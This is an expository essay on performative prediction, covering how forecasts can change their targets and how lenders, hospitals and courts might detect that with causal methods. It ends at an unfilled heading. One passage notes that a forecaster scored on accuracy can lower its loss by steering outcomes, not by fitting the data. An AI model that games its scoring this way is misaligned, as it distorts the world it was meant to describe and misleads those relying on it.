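# Telling apart forecasts an AI system can influence from ones it cannot

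## What it means for a forecast to influence its target

A forecast is performative if publishing or using it changes the probability of its target. The target is the event or quantity being forecast, as somebody will eventually measure it. A forecast of a solar eclipse is not performative, because the eclipse will happen at the same time whatever an observatory predicts or publishes. A bank's forecast that a borrower will default can be performative. If the bank predicts a high risk of default, it may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the monthly payments harder to meet, and the borrower may then default on a loan they could have repaid on ordinary terms. *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) draws the same contrast between predictions in astronomy, which only describe, and predictions about people, which are part of the system they describe.

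Machine-learning models now make very large numbers of forecasts about borrowers, drivers, pupils and patients, and their developers often do not know whether those forecasts change the outcomes they predict. Accuracy does not show whether they do, because a lender whose model predicts defaults accurately may have identified people who would have defaulted anyway, or may be helping to cause their defaults.

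### Influence as a causal difference

Write Y for the target and Ŷ ("Y-hat") for the forecast, and let Y = 1 mean that the event happens. The forecast influences the target if there are two possible forecasts, a and b, for which

Pr(Y = 1 | do(Ŷ = a)) ≠ Pr(Y = 1 | do(Ŷ = b)).

The expression do(Ŷ = a) means that someone sets the forecast to a from outside, regardless of the model's output, and leaves everything else to run as usual. The size of the influence is the difference between the event's probabilities under two different forecasts set this way. A forecast is self-fulfilling if raising it makes the event more likely, and self-defeating if raising it makes the event less likely. For a quantity such as travel time, the comparison uses averages instead of probabilities.

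The do-operator is used with causal diagrams, which have a dot for each quantity and an arrow from each quantity to any other it directly affects. In the loan case, one arrow runs from the borrower's circumstances X (income, debts, past payments) to the forecast Ŷ, because the model computes the forecast from them. Another runs from X to default Y, because people with heavy debts default more often. There may also be a path of arrows from the forecast to default, perhaps through the interest rate. To work out do(Ŷ = a), we delete every arrow that points into Ŷ, set Ŷ to a, and follow the arrows that leave it. If none of them leads to Y, the probability of default is the same for every a.

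A forecast can be correlated with its target without influencing it. Suppose half of a bank's borrowers have light debts and default with probability 0.05, and the other half have heavy debts and default with probability 0.25. A model forecasts exactly these probabilities, but nobody reads the forecasts. The default rate is 0.20 higher among borrowers with the higher forecast because debt affects both the forecast and the chance of default. If every forecast were changed to 0.25, 15 percent of all borrowers would default. The rate would be the same if every forecast were changed to 0.05, so the forecasts have zero influence on default.

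Experimenters have occasionally applied the do-operation to forecasts about people. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, recount the best-known case, which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson published in 1968. All the children at one elementary school took an intelligence test that their teachers believed could predict intellectual "blooming". The researchers then told the teachers that about 20 percent of the children were likely to bloom. They had chosen these children at random, so a child's ability could not affect the forecast. Eight months later, the named children had gained significantly more in IQ than the others. Later reviewers have warned against overstating the size of such effects, but assigning forecasts at random is the right way to test whether they influence their targets.

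A coarser comparison is between using a forecasting system and not using it. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift* (2024) writes the two cases as do(D = 1), where an institution deploys the model, and do(D = 0), where it does not. Deploying a system can affect outcomes even when changing an individual forecast would not. Suppose a bank installs a scoring system and at the same time starts to telephone every borrower, whatever the score. Deploying the system may well reduce defaults, although changing a borrower's score from a to b would have no effect.

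### How a forecast reaches its target

The most familiar way a forecast influences its target is through people who read it and act on it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes drivers leaving a concert who all take the road that a navigation system predicts will be fastest, so that road is no longer the fastest. Election forecasts also work through their readers, by changing who votes.

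In other cases the person concerned never sees the forecast, because an institution or a piece of software acts on it directly, as with the lender's interest rate. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives another example, in which a platform's model predicts that a visitor will like a video. The platform displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Whether a forecast makes the predicted outcome more or less likely depends on how the institution uses it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two hospital forecasts. A high predicted risk of readmission can trigger follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital, while a high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

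A forecast may also influence its target through other models that use it. Fybish and Susnjak report work on feedback loops that arise when a model's predictions become inputs to later predictions. For example, a credit score that feeds an insurer's pricing model and an employer's screening model may affect the borrower's solvency through a higher premium or a lost job. The developer of the original score may not see how those other models use it.

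Finally, a forecast can change what is recorded by the source used to settle the question. King and Mertens give the example of predictive policing. Software forecasts high crime in a district, the police send extra patrols there, and the patrols record more crime than they would have otherwise. The forecast has increased recorded crime, but not necessarily the amount of crime committed. Whether it has influenced its target depends on which of these is the target, so the definition of a target has to include how it will be measured.

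A forecast can change a lot of behaviour without affecting its target. Eclipse forecasts lead people to book hotels and buy dark glasses, but neither affects the eclipse. If the target were instead hotel occupancy on the day of the eclipse, the same announcement would influence it.

### Changes in outcomes, changes in who is predicted, and drift

The probability of a record with features x and outcome y is Pr(x) × Pr(y | x), where the first factor describes which cases arise and the second describes what happens to each kind of case. Deploying a model can change either factor. Outcome performativity is a change in the second factor that occurs because the prediction for a person or item alters that same person's or item's outcome, as in the example of the bank's higher interest rate.

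Changes in the first factor look similar in a summary table. Suppose the bank with light and heavy debtors begins to refuse everyone whose forecast is 0.25. Its default rate falls from 15 percent to 5 percent because it has changed who its borrowers are, but no borrower has become less likely to default on a given loan. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a triage system that alters which patients come to a hospital and when, without changing the relation between symptoms and illness. People may also change their own features. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a family that buys books after learning that a model of student success uses the number of books in the house. The purchase changes the prediction for the child but may not affect the child's schooling.

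Whether such a shift counts as influence depends on the target. A forecast of the default rate across the bank's whole loan book can change that rate by changing which borrowers the bank takes on, but a forecast of whether a particular applicant would repay a particular loan cannot affect its target in this way.

Drift from outside can also look like influence. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish exogenous changes in data, such as an ageing population, from endogenous ones, which the model's deployment causes. If a bank installs a scoring model shortly before a recession, defaults will rise, but they would have risen without the model too. Outside changes can also hide influence. If a self-fulfilling score pushes defaults up while a growing economy pulls them down, the recorded rate may stay flat. So comparing outcomes before and after deployment doesn't measure the model's influence.

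### Morgenstern and the replies of 1954

Economists met this problem long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern's *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928) concluded that economic forecasting was impossible in principle with the tools of economic theory and statistics. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report his argument, any economic forecast published with authority and reach would itself cause economic activity, which would change the outcome. Morgenstern thought this difficulty applied to forecasts of social events in general, but not to forecasts of natural events. According to Antholz (2006), in *Geschichte der quantitativen Konjunkturprognose-Evaluation in Deutschland*, his verdict shaped German economics for decades. The Depression also made it seem right, because the business-cycle institute in Berlin had suggested in February 1928 that the next few years might be calmer than the last four. But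 the institute's failure to predict the slump that began in 1929 is not evidence that forecasts change outcomes.

Two formal replies appeared in 1954. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, considered prices, and Herbert Simon considered elections. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which nobody hears and which therefore has no effects, from a public one, and asked when a public prediction could still come true. Let R(f) be the outcome that follows when the forecaster publishes f. A public prediction f is correct if R(f) = f, that is, if f is a fixed point of R.

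Some forecast f satisfies R(f) = f whenever the outcome is bounded and R is continuous. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the difference R(f) − f cannot be negative at f = 0 or positive at f = 1. Because the difference is continuous, it must equal zero at some f from 0 to 1. Suppose some voters rally to whoever seems to be losing, so that a candidate with a published share f receives R(f) = 0.66 − 0.2f. A forecast of 60 percent produces 54 percent, a forecast of 50 percent produces 56 percent, and a forecast of 55 percent produces 55 percent.

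The proof shows that a correct forecast exists but gives no method for finding it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know R, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief has its own fixed point. Forecasters may never learn which one applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a more general model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. Palacio-Vera's model also covers a case neither side had considered, in which everyone does what they expect everyone else to do, as in a bank run. A fully believed public forecast can then be correct even if no correct private forecast was possible.

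Morgenstern was therefore wrong that influence always makes forecasts less accurate, although it can. Because an influenced forecast can still be accurate, developers cannot rely on errors to detect influence.

### The framework of performative prediction

Juan Perdomo and three colleagues brought the question into machine learning in 2020, when they founded the study of performative prediction. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution that deploying a model does not change. Their framework replaces this fixed distribution with a distribution map, which assigns to a model with parameters θ the distribution D(θ) of features and outcomes after the model is deployed.

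Two imaginary worlds illustrate the definitions. In both, a bank's borrowers all look alike, so its model is a single number f, the forecast probability of default. In world A, the actual probability of default is 0.10 regardless of f. In world B, it is 0.05 + 0.5f, because the bank charges borrowers more when f is higher.

The risk of a model on a distribution is its average loss there, for example the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. The performative risk is the loss on the distribution that the model itself brings about:

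PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two standards for a good model under this definition. A model is performatively stable if, on the data that model brings about, no other model has a lower loss. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is each model's loss on the data it would itself bring about. The two standards coincide when the distribution map is constant. In world A, both give a forecast of 0.10.

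In world B they disagree. The stable forecast is again 0.10, since it produces a default rate of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 and no other number fits those data better. The performative risk under squared error works out at 0.05 + 0.4f. At the stable forecast that is 0.09, and at f = 0 it is only 0.05. A forecast of zero is wrong, as one borrower in twenty still defaults, but it makes defaults rarer and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, in contrast to learning, which means fitting the data as they currently are. On data collected under the stable forecast, zero looks like a mistake, with a loss of 0.10 against 0.09. All of its advantage comes from moving the world. (What this does to the incentives of a forecaster that somebody scores on accuracy is a subject for later.)

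Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining the model on the data that arose since the last deployment. In world B, a bank that starts with a forecast of 0 sees 5 percent of borrowers default and raises its forecast to 0.05. The default rate then rises to 7.5 percent, then 8.75 percent, and so on towards 10 percent, and each round of retraining halves the distance to the stable forecast. The 2020 theorem generalises this. The distribution map is ε-sensitive if a change in the model's parameters moves the data by at most ε times the size of that change. Repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if ε < γ/β, where γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum and β measures how strongly the loss gradient responds to changes in the data. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In world B, ε is 0.5 and γ equals β,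 so the distance halves.

Retraining can converge to a bad model. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic give an example of a self-fulfilling forecast where, if the effect is of intermediate strength, retraining converges to the stable model, which has the highest performative risk of any available model. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a developer can certify that a model is stable by checking that it minimises the loss on the data that its own deployment produces, but certifying that it is optimal requires knowing how other models would do on the data they would produce. Stability also doesn't show whether the forecast has any influence, because influence depends on the whole distribution map and a single deployment shows only one of the map's values.

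### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose the bank has used a forecast of 0.10 for years. The table shows the probability of default in each world under that forecast and under two others that the bank might impose from outside.

| Forecast | Default in world A | Default in world B |
|---|---|---|
| do(Ŷ = 0) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| do(Ŷ = 0.10) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| do(Ŷ = 0.20) | 0.10 | 0.15 |

In both worlds the forecast is perfectly calibrated, since 10 percent of the cases that receive a forecast of 10 percent default. The records are statistically identical and would remain so after a million more loans at the same forecast. No analysis of them could tell the worlds apart, because the worlds differ only in what would happen under forecasts that the bank never makes.

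The bank can tell the two worlds apart with fair confidence by forcing a forecast of 0.20 on 500 randomly chosen borrowers and treating them as it would treat anyone with that forecast. It should expect about 50 defaults in world A and about 75 in world B, with a standard deviation of seven or eight in either case. In world B, however, the test itself causes about 25 of those defaults. A forced forecast of zero is just as informative about the slope, with 50 expected defaults in world A and 25 in world B, and it causes no defaults. Rosenthal and Jacobson made a similar choice at their school, where the only false expectations they gave teachers were favorable ones.

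The bank's early history alone cannot show whether its forecasts influenced defaults, even though the forecasts varied during retraining. In world B, the default rate climbed from 5 percent to 7.5 to 8.75 as the forecasts rose, but a slowly worsening economy could have produced the same sequence without any influence from the forecasts.

### Why calibration cannot serve as a test

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that under outcome performativity, a learner can find calibrated forecasts efficiently without knowing how forecasts affect outcomes. This holds even when the effect is more complicated than the straight-line response in World B, and it often takes about the same resources as ordinary supervised learning. We therefore can't rely on persistent miscalibration to reveal that forecasts influence outcomes.

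The result concerns a strong form of calibration. Let p be the forecast for a case with features x and outcome y. For every test function c in a chosen collection, the average of c(x, p)(y − p) must be close to zero. When a test function picks out a group, such as borrowers under thirty with forecasts near 0.2, the average forecast in that group must be close to the average outcome.

The proof reduces the problem to a harder game in which, each round, the learner commits to a prediction rule and an opponent who knows the rule chooses the outcome. Existing algorithms keep the accumulated calibration error small against any opponent, and a world that responds to forecasts is one such opponent. Perdomo runs such an algorithm for n rounds against the real world, then builds a final predictor that picks one of the n earlier rules at random for each new case. With high probability, its calibration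 error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the data halves the error.

The theorem requires outcomes within a bounded range and a fixed population of cases. Unlike the arguments of 1954, it does not require R to be continuous. This matters in practice because, for example, if school counsellors give extra help to every pupil below some predicted chance of graduating, the response jumps at the cut-off.

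A predictor can use randomness where the earlier argument relied on continuity. In Perdomo's example, the event has probability p + 0.01 when the forecast p is at most one half, and p − 0.01 when it is higher, so no single forecast is correct. A predictor that chooses with equal probability between 0.5 and a number very slightly above it is correct on average. It also passes, to any desired precision, every bounded test that varies continuously with the forecast, although sorting cases by the exact forecast would still reveal an error of one percentage point. This predictor is nearly useless because its average squared error is about 0.25, while always forecasting 0 or always forecasting 1 would make the outcome almost certain and reduce the error to 0.01.

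As Perdomo remarks, someone who examined only the outcomes of such a predictor could easily conclude that it was an excellent forecaster with no effect on events. King and Mertens argue similarly, from philosophy, that a self-fulfilling forecast produces no error signal, so nothing prompts the people or machines that rely on it to look for a mistake. Miscalibration is no better as evidence of influence, since ordinary drift also produces it.

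Variation in the forecast that is unrelated to the case can reveal influence. Suppose borrowers who are alike in every recorded respect are randomly given forecasts of 0.10 or 0.20, and then default at rates of 10 and 20 percent respectively. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they must also be causing the difference, because nothing else distinguishes the two groups except chance. Most deployed models compute their forecasts from the features without randomizing, so their logs seldom contain such a comparison.

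## Why ordinary records usually cannot settle the question

Suppose a lender has ten years of records and has never randomised anything. Each record contains a borrower's features X at the time of the application, the score Ŷ, which is the probability of default that the lender's model forecast from those features, and the outcome Y, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted. Whether the scores influence defaults depends on what would have happened under different scores. For most deployed models, the lender cannot learn this from its records, however many it has.

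### Good models sort people who already differ

Suppose 23 percent of borrowers with high scores defaulted, against 7 percent with low scores. Scores that push people into default could produce this gap, but so could scores with no influence, as in the earlier example of light and heavy debtors. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) explain in *Actions Have Consequences* that comparing the outcomes of two groups is fair only if the groups have similar features, but fitting a classifier makes the groups' features as different as possible. A test that compares outcomes by predicted class will therefore often detect influence where there is none.

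The same sorting can hide real influence. If the lender offers debt counselling to everyone with a high score, and the counselling prevents a third of their defaults, high-scored borrowers may still default far more often than low-scored ones. Someone looking at the raw gap might conclude that high scores lead to more defaults, although the counselling they trigger prevents some.

Statisticians call it confounding when a common cause, such as debt, affects both the score and the outcome. The usual remedy is to compare borrowers with the same recorded features. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025) describes the two conditions on which most such comparisons rely. Unconfoundedness means that, among borrowers with the same recorded features, whatever determines the score is connected with default only through the score. Overlap means that similar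 borrowers sometimes receive different scores.

Loan officers who judge applications by hand usually provide overlap, since two officers may disagree about the same file. But they may also react to things nobody records, such as an applicant's manner, and this threatens unconfoundedness. Narita and Yata (2021) point out in *Algorithm is Experiment* that if an algorithm uses only its recorded inputs, its decisions are independent of everything unrecorded, given those inputs, so unconfoundedness holds. If the algorithm is also deterministic, though, there is no overlap, because everyone with the same inputs gets the same score and the lender cannot compare them with similar applicants who were scored differently.

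An analyst who leaves a feature out of the comparison brings back confounding, even though overlap seems to be restored. Borrowers with equal debts and incomes will then have different scores, because the model also used their past payments. But past payments also predict default, so the analyst can't tell whether a difference in default rates comes from the scores or from the past payments.

### A rival explanation that fits every record

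Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. The quantity they want is the average outcome among people with features x if someone set their prediction to ŷ:

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)].

A lender that knew M could calculate the default rate under any new scoring model f before deploying it, by substituting f(x) for ŷ. M is based on the causal diagram from the earlier loan example, which has an arrow from the score to default. The diagram leaves out any effect of the scoring model on people's features or on who applies, and any effect of one person's score on another person's outcome.

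M is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine it. More exactly, every function that satisfies the analyst's assumptions and matches M on the recorded combinations of x and ŷ must also match M on all the others. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that when predictions affect outcomes and the deployed model f is deterministic, M is not identifiable without further assumptions.

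The proof constructs a rival function, h(x, ŷ) = M(x, f(x)), which always uses the old model's score, f(x), whatever the value of ŷ. In the records every ŷ equals f(x), so h and M have the same value on every row. They differ only when someone receives a score that the old model would not have given them, which changes the outcome under M but not under h.

For example, let x be a borrower's debts as a fraction of the maximum the lender accepts, so x runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the model gives each borrower a score of 0.4x. The table shows three explanations of the lender's records and what each implies for a borrower with x = 0.5.

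| Probability of default | At the recorded score, 0.20 | At a new score, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2x + 0.5ŷ (debt and score both matter) | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.4x (only debt matters) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| ŷ (only the score matters) | 0.20 | 0.10 |

All three explanations give a default rate of 0.4x for every borrower in the archive, so the archive cannot distinguish them. The scores here range from 0 to 0.4, whereas the two worlds compared earlier had a single forecast for everybody, but that variation does not help. To tell the explanations apart, the lender needs scores that vary among borrowers with the same x.

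Public institutions often choose deterministic scores so that people can see how the rules work. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) examines one from Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges can consult a risk assessment when deciding whether to release people before trial. Part of the assessment flags people who may commit a new violent crime. It adds up points, such as one for a pending charge and two or three for a current violent offence, and raises the flag at four. In an experiment, judges saw the assessment in 948 of 1,891 cases, chosen at random, so the data can be used to measure the effect of showing it to them. But nobody with three points ever received a flag, so the effect of flagging such a person can only be extrapolated.

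### Three exceptions and their assumptions

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also found three situations in which records do determine M. The simplest is random noise in the predictions. Suppose the lender tosses a coin for each borrower to decide whether to raise or lower the score by 0.05. Borrowers with x = 0.5 then have scores of 0.15 or 0.25. These two groups default at rates of 17.5 and 22.5 percent if debt and score both matter, as in the table's first row, but both default at 20 percent if only debt matters.

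Noise identifies the effect only of scores that it can produce. The coin tosses never give this borrower a score of 0.60, so they cannot be used to estimate that score's effect. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call this requirement output overlap, which means that any score a new model might give to a person with features x must be one that the old model could also have given. Some organisations already add suitable noise for differential privacy, a method of protecting individuals' data. Noise that can take any value, such as Laplace noise, provides overlap with every possible new model. For lenders, however, random scores would mean random interest rates, and the researchers note that regulation currently prevents this.

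The next exception needs no randomness, but it does need a model more complex than the true relationship between features and outcomes. Suppose the true default rate is αx + βŷ, with α and β unknown, and the score is a quadratic function of debt, ŷ = kx² + qx. An analyst who assumes the correct linear form looks for numbers α′ and β′ that fit the records. Substituting the formula for the score gives

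α′x + β′(kx² + qx) = αx + β(kx² + qx).

The x² terms match only if β′k = βk, and the x terms match only if α′ + β′q = α + βq. If k is not zero, then β′ = β and therefore α′ = α. If k is zero, the records determine only the sum α + βq, and the analyst cannot separate the score's effect from the effect of debt. For example, with α = 0.2, β = 0.5 and a score of 0.3x² + 0.1x, the default rate in the records is 0.25x + 0.15x². Since the analyst has assumed that the effect of debt is linear, the x² term must come from the score, and the score's effect is 0.15/0.3 = 0.5.

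All of this depends on the assumption that debt's direct effect on the default rate is linear. If the score had no influence and debt alone produced a default rate of 0.25x + 0.15x², the records would be identical. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues argue that modern models are often more complex than the relationships they describe, and that there is no particular reason to expect the direct effect of features to resemble the effect of predictions. But developers make models complex so that they can fit complicated relationships.

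This exception also fails when the score is exactly accurate. If the score matched the default rate at every level of debt, it would satisfy f(x) = 0.2x + 0.5f(x), so f(x) would be 0.4x, a straight line. A lender that retrains until its scores are exactly right therefore removes the curvature that made the effect identifiable.

The last exception applies to predictions with only a few possible values. Suppose the lender labels borrowers "standard" below x = 0.5 and "high risk" above it, and the default rate jumps from 10 to 16 percent at that point. If the direct effect of debt is smooth, it cannot cause the jump, so the label must have added six percentage points. To apply this estimate to all borrowers, the analyst must assume that the effects are separable, meaning that the outcome is one function of x plus another function of the label. Any change in default with x among borrowers with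 the same label then comes from debt alone. The analyst can use those changes to reconstruct the direct effect of debt on both sides of the cut-off and attribute the remaining difference to the label. If a high-risk label harms heavily indebted borrowers more than others, separability fails and the six-point estimate applies only near x = 0.5.

### What happens when a lender extrapolates anyway

A lender might ignore all this, train a new model on X and Y, and expect it to go on working after deployment. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues calculated the cost when the outcome is some function of X plus αŶ, so that α is the strength of the influence. Let d² be the average squared difference between the old model's predictions and the new one's. If the trained model fits the old data as well as possible, deploying the new predictions raises its expected loss by an amount between

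(m/2)α²d² and (M/2)α²d²,

where m and M are here the smallest and largest curvature of the loss function. For squared error both are 2, so the increase is exactly α²d². If α is 0.5 and the new scores typically differ from the old ones by 0.1, the mean squared error rises by 0.0025, which amounts to a typical error of five percentage points. Doubling either the influence or the difference between the models quadruples the increase. Retraining that has converged leaves the predictions unchanged, so d² is zero and the lender sees no increase even if its scores have a strong influence.

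Including the old scores as an extra feature can make a learner worse, even though it looks like an improvement. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this on 2018 census records of about 196,000 Californians, with income as the outcome. The data were semi-synthetic because the features were real but the researchers wrote the rule for how predictions changed outcomes, so they knew the right answer. They generated the training data with a predictor fitted to the real incomes, and the test data with a very different predictor trained on randomly shuffled incomes. They then compared a learner that received only the features, X, with one that also received the old scores, Ŷ.

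When the original predictor was linear and deterministic, the learner with access to Ŷ did worse than the learner without it. It learned the formula (1 + α)Ŷ, which attributes the whole outcome to the prediction, as in the last row of the table. This formula fitted the training data but had a large error under the new predictor at every strength of influence. The error of the learner without Ŷ grew with α but was always smaller. The formula also shows that a regression coefficient can be a misleading measure of influence. At α = 0, the coefficient of Ŷ is 1, even though the predictions have no effect.

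Adding random noise to the original predictions removed the problem, as did giving the original predictor squared and cross terms or rounding its output to four values. In each case, the learner with Ŷ did as well as a model trained directly on data from the new predictor. With 200,000 training examples, even slight noise was enough. With 5,000, the errors became larger and more variable as the new predictor moved further from the old one, so the researchers recommend changing a deployed model gradually.

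Including the prediction Ŷ still helped in most cases when the learner assumed the wrong form for the outcome, but when predictions had very little influence, leaving it out gave slightly better accuracy. Such a learner can attribute a correlation to the prediction when it has other causes. The method is least reliable when the influence is close to zero, which matters for a lender that does not know whether its scores have any influence.

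The researchers built the estimators' assumptions into the data, so these experiments show that the estimators work when those assumptions hold, but not how often real lenders, schools or hospitals meet them.

### Randomised trials

The surest way to obtain overlap is to assign predictions by chance. Gower-Winter and Krempl formalise the simplest version for predictions with two values. A coin toss gives each case a prediction of 0 or 1, and a standard statistical test compares how often the event happens in the two groups. The developer can run this trial while collecting training data, before building any model. The test compares overall averages, so it can miss predictions that help some people and harm as many others. It can also miss a small average effect if the trial has too few cases, so a negative result does not show that the predictions have no influence.

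The probabilities need not be equal, provided that they are above zero and the analyst knows them. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the formula for inverse propensity weighting. Let T = 1 if a case receives a high score, and let e(X) be the probability of that for a case with features X. If X includes all the common causes, then

E[Y | do(T = 1)] = E[YT / e(X)].

Suppose a lender has 1,000 heavily indebted borrowers, who default with probability 0.25 whatever their score, and 1,000 lightly indebted ones, who default with probability 0.05 whatever their score. The lender gives high scores at random to 90 percent of the heavily indebted borrowers and 10 percent of the lightly indebted ones. High-scored borrowers then default at a rate of 23 percent and low-scored borrowers at 7 percent, even though the scores have no influence on default. Weighting borrowers by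 how likely they were to get their score removes this difference. About 225 heavily indebted and 5 lightly indebted borrowers with high scores default. Dividing each count by that group's probability of a high score gives 225/0.9 + 5/0.1 = 300 defaults among 2,000 borrowers, or 15 percent. The same calculation for low scores also gives 15 percent.

An analyst who did not record the 90 and 10 percent would have to estimate them, which is easy with two kinds of borrower but may be very hard with hundreds of features. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) argues for experiments mainly on this ground, since a causal effect that is identifiable in principle may still be impossible to estimate well unless the assignment probabilities are known. Recommender systems that already make random choices can also supply these probabilities.

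What a trial can show depends on what it randomises. The Dane County trial randomised whether a judge saw an assessment. In a college admissions experiment, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) randomised which of two models' scores reviewers saw for each applicant. This design creates overlap without showing anyone an invented score, but only for applicants whom the two models scored differently. Seeing the more favourable score had a small effect on admission, statistically indistinguishable from zero in every demographic group. The experiment did not follow applicants after the decision, so it measured the effect of the score on admission but not on students' later results.

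Randomising individual predictions can also miss part of a system's effect when there is interference, meaning that one person's prediction changes another person's outcome. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider a case in which a person's own prediction has an effect α on their outcome and the average prediction among their neighbours has an effect β. Changing one person's prediction reveals only α, but deploying a new model also changes the neighbours' predictions, so the total effect is α + β. To measure the total, a trial would have to randomise whole groups of neighbours together.

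### Regression discontinuity

Many institutions will not randomise but do use cut-offs. A regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cut-off that changes their treatment. Borrowers with scores of 0.199 and 0.201 are almost alike, but only the second pays the higher rate, so a jump in defaults at 0.20 measures the effect of crossing the cut-off. This assumes that everything else relevant to default varies smoothly there. The comparison fails if applicants can adjust their figures to score just below the cut-off, or if another rule uses the same one.

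The estimate applies to borrowers near the cut-off, and extending it to others requires assumptions about how outcomes vary with the score. Cai and colleagues found the exact condition under which records determine an average effect, even without overlap. The condition is that whenever two candidate accounts of how people's features, treatments and outcomes are related imply different average outcomes, they also differ in something the records show, either the mix of features or the outcomes of people who received the treatment. The rival function of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues violates this condition because it implies the same records but different outcomes under new scores.

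For regression discontinuity, earlier proofs that the average effect across everyone can be worked out from the data required expected outcomes to follow straight lines. Cai and colleagues show that the outcomes can follow polynomials of any degree. Two polynomials that agree over a whole interval agree everywhere, so the curve for borrowers below the cut-off also determines what would have happened to those above it without the higher rate. But we cannot confirm from records below the cut-off that the same polynomial continues above it.

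A more cautious analyst can settle for bounds. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) derives them by assuming only that outcomes change smoothly. Suppose borrowers just below a debt ratio of 0.5 default at a rate of 10 percent with a standard label, and that this rate can change by at most half a percentage point for each 0.01 change in the ratio. At a debt ratio of 0.8, the default rate with a standard label could then be anything from 0 to 25 percent. If borrowers there carry a high-risk label and default at a rate of 22 percent, the label's effect may be anything from a 3-point decrease to a 22-point increase. Ben-Michael and colleagues used bounds to look for better rules in Dane County that would be safe even in the worst case. For the violence flag, they found an improvement only when they gave fairly little weight to the harm of a new violent crime. Otherwise their method kept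 the existing rule.

Comparing patients just above and just below an alert threshold is harder when their scores change over time. Hospital software may recalculate a patient's risk many times and send an alert when it crosses the threshold. Analysts sometimes classify patients by their highest score, which shows whether an alert ever went out. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) examines what happens when treatment changes the later scores. If the threshold is 60, a patient who reaches 62 and is treated promptly may never go higher, though the score might have reached 80 without treatment. Patients with a maximum just above 60 may therefore include many whom the alert helped, so they are no longer comparable with patients just below 60.

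Models that developers update raise a different difficulty, because the same patient would have had different scores in different months. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) calculates the score each patient would have had under the models and thresholds the hospital used for earlier patients. It then compares patients using all of these scores. If the model never changes, the method reduces to an ordinary regression discontinuity.

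### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable shifts the score but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose a fault at a data supplier raises the scores of applicants with odd file numbers by 0.05, and they then default one percentage point more often than applicants with even numbers. Dividing 0.01 by 0.05 gives an effect of 0.2, so raising a score by 0.1 would add two percentage points to the chance of default. This assumes that file numbers are unrelated to the risk of default and that the fault affected default only through the score. The second assumption, called the exclusion restriction, would fail if the same fault had also sent out incorrect bills. The result applies to the borrowers whose scores the fault changed, over the range in which it changed them.

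Developers can also create an instrument on purpose. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, proposed adding a small random number ν to each prediction in a running system and measuring whether later quantities move with it. If the effect is linear, its estimated slope is the covariance of the later quantity with ν, divided by the variance of ν. Because ν is random, it is uncorrelated with the trends and habits that may make today's predictions resemble tomorrow's. Wager and colleagues looked for effects on the model's own next prediction. To measure effects on the target, a developer must use the target as the later quantity, because, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out, one cannot determine how predictions affect outcomes from a sequence of predictions alone. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) notes that more noise makes the measurement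 more precise but the predictions users receive less accurate.

The exclusion restriction matters most when the analyst wants to know how a forecast has its effect. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes research that treats an algorithm's recommendation as an encouragement and assumes that it affects people only by changing the final decision. A lender could use random scores in this way to estimate how interest rates affect default, but the estimate would be wrong if the scores also changed credit limits. The lender does not need this assumption to find out whether the scores influence default at all, because the difference in default between borrowers randomly assigned different scores already includes the effects of rates, limits and everything else the scores change.

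Narita and Yata use one calculation to cover both randomised assignment and cut-offs. For each set of features, they calculate the average rate at which the algorithm would recommend the treatment in a tiny neighbourhood around it. The treatment's effect is identifiable exactly where this average is strictly between 0 and 1. A randomising algorithm can meet this condition everywhere, but a deterministic one meets it only along the boundary between the two recommendations. The analyst finds the average by running the algorithm on many random points nearby, and so needs a copy of the algorithm.

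One study applied the method to a rule that allocated pandemic relief money to American hospitals. A simple regression suggested that each extra million dollars let a hospital take 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. When the study controlled for the neighbourhood average, the estimated effect disappeared or became slightly negative. Most of the apparent benefit came from differences between the hospitals that the rule selected and the others.

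### What the lender has to log

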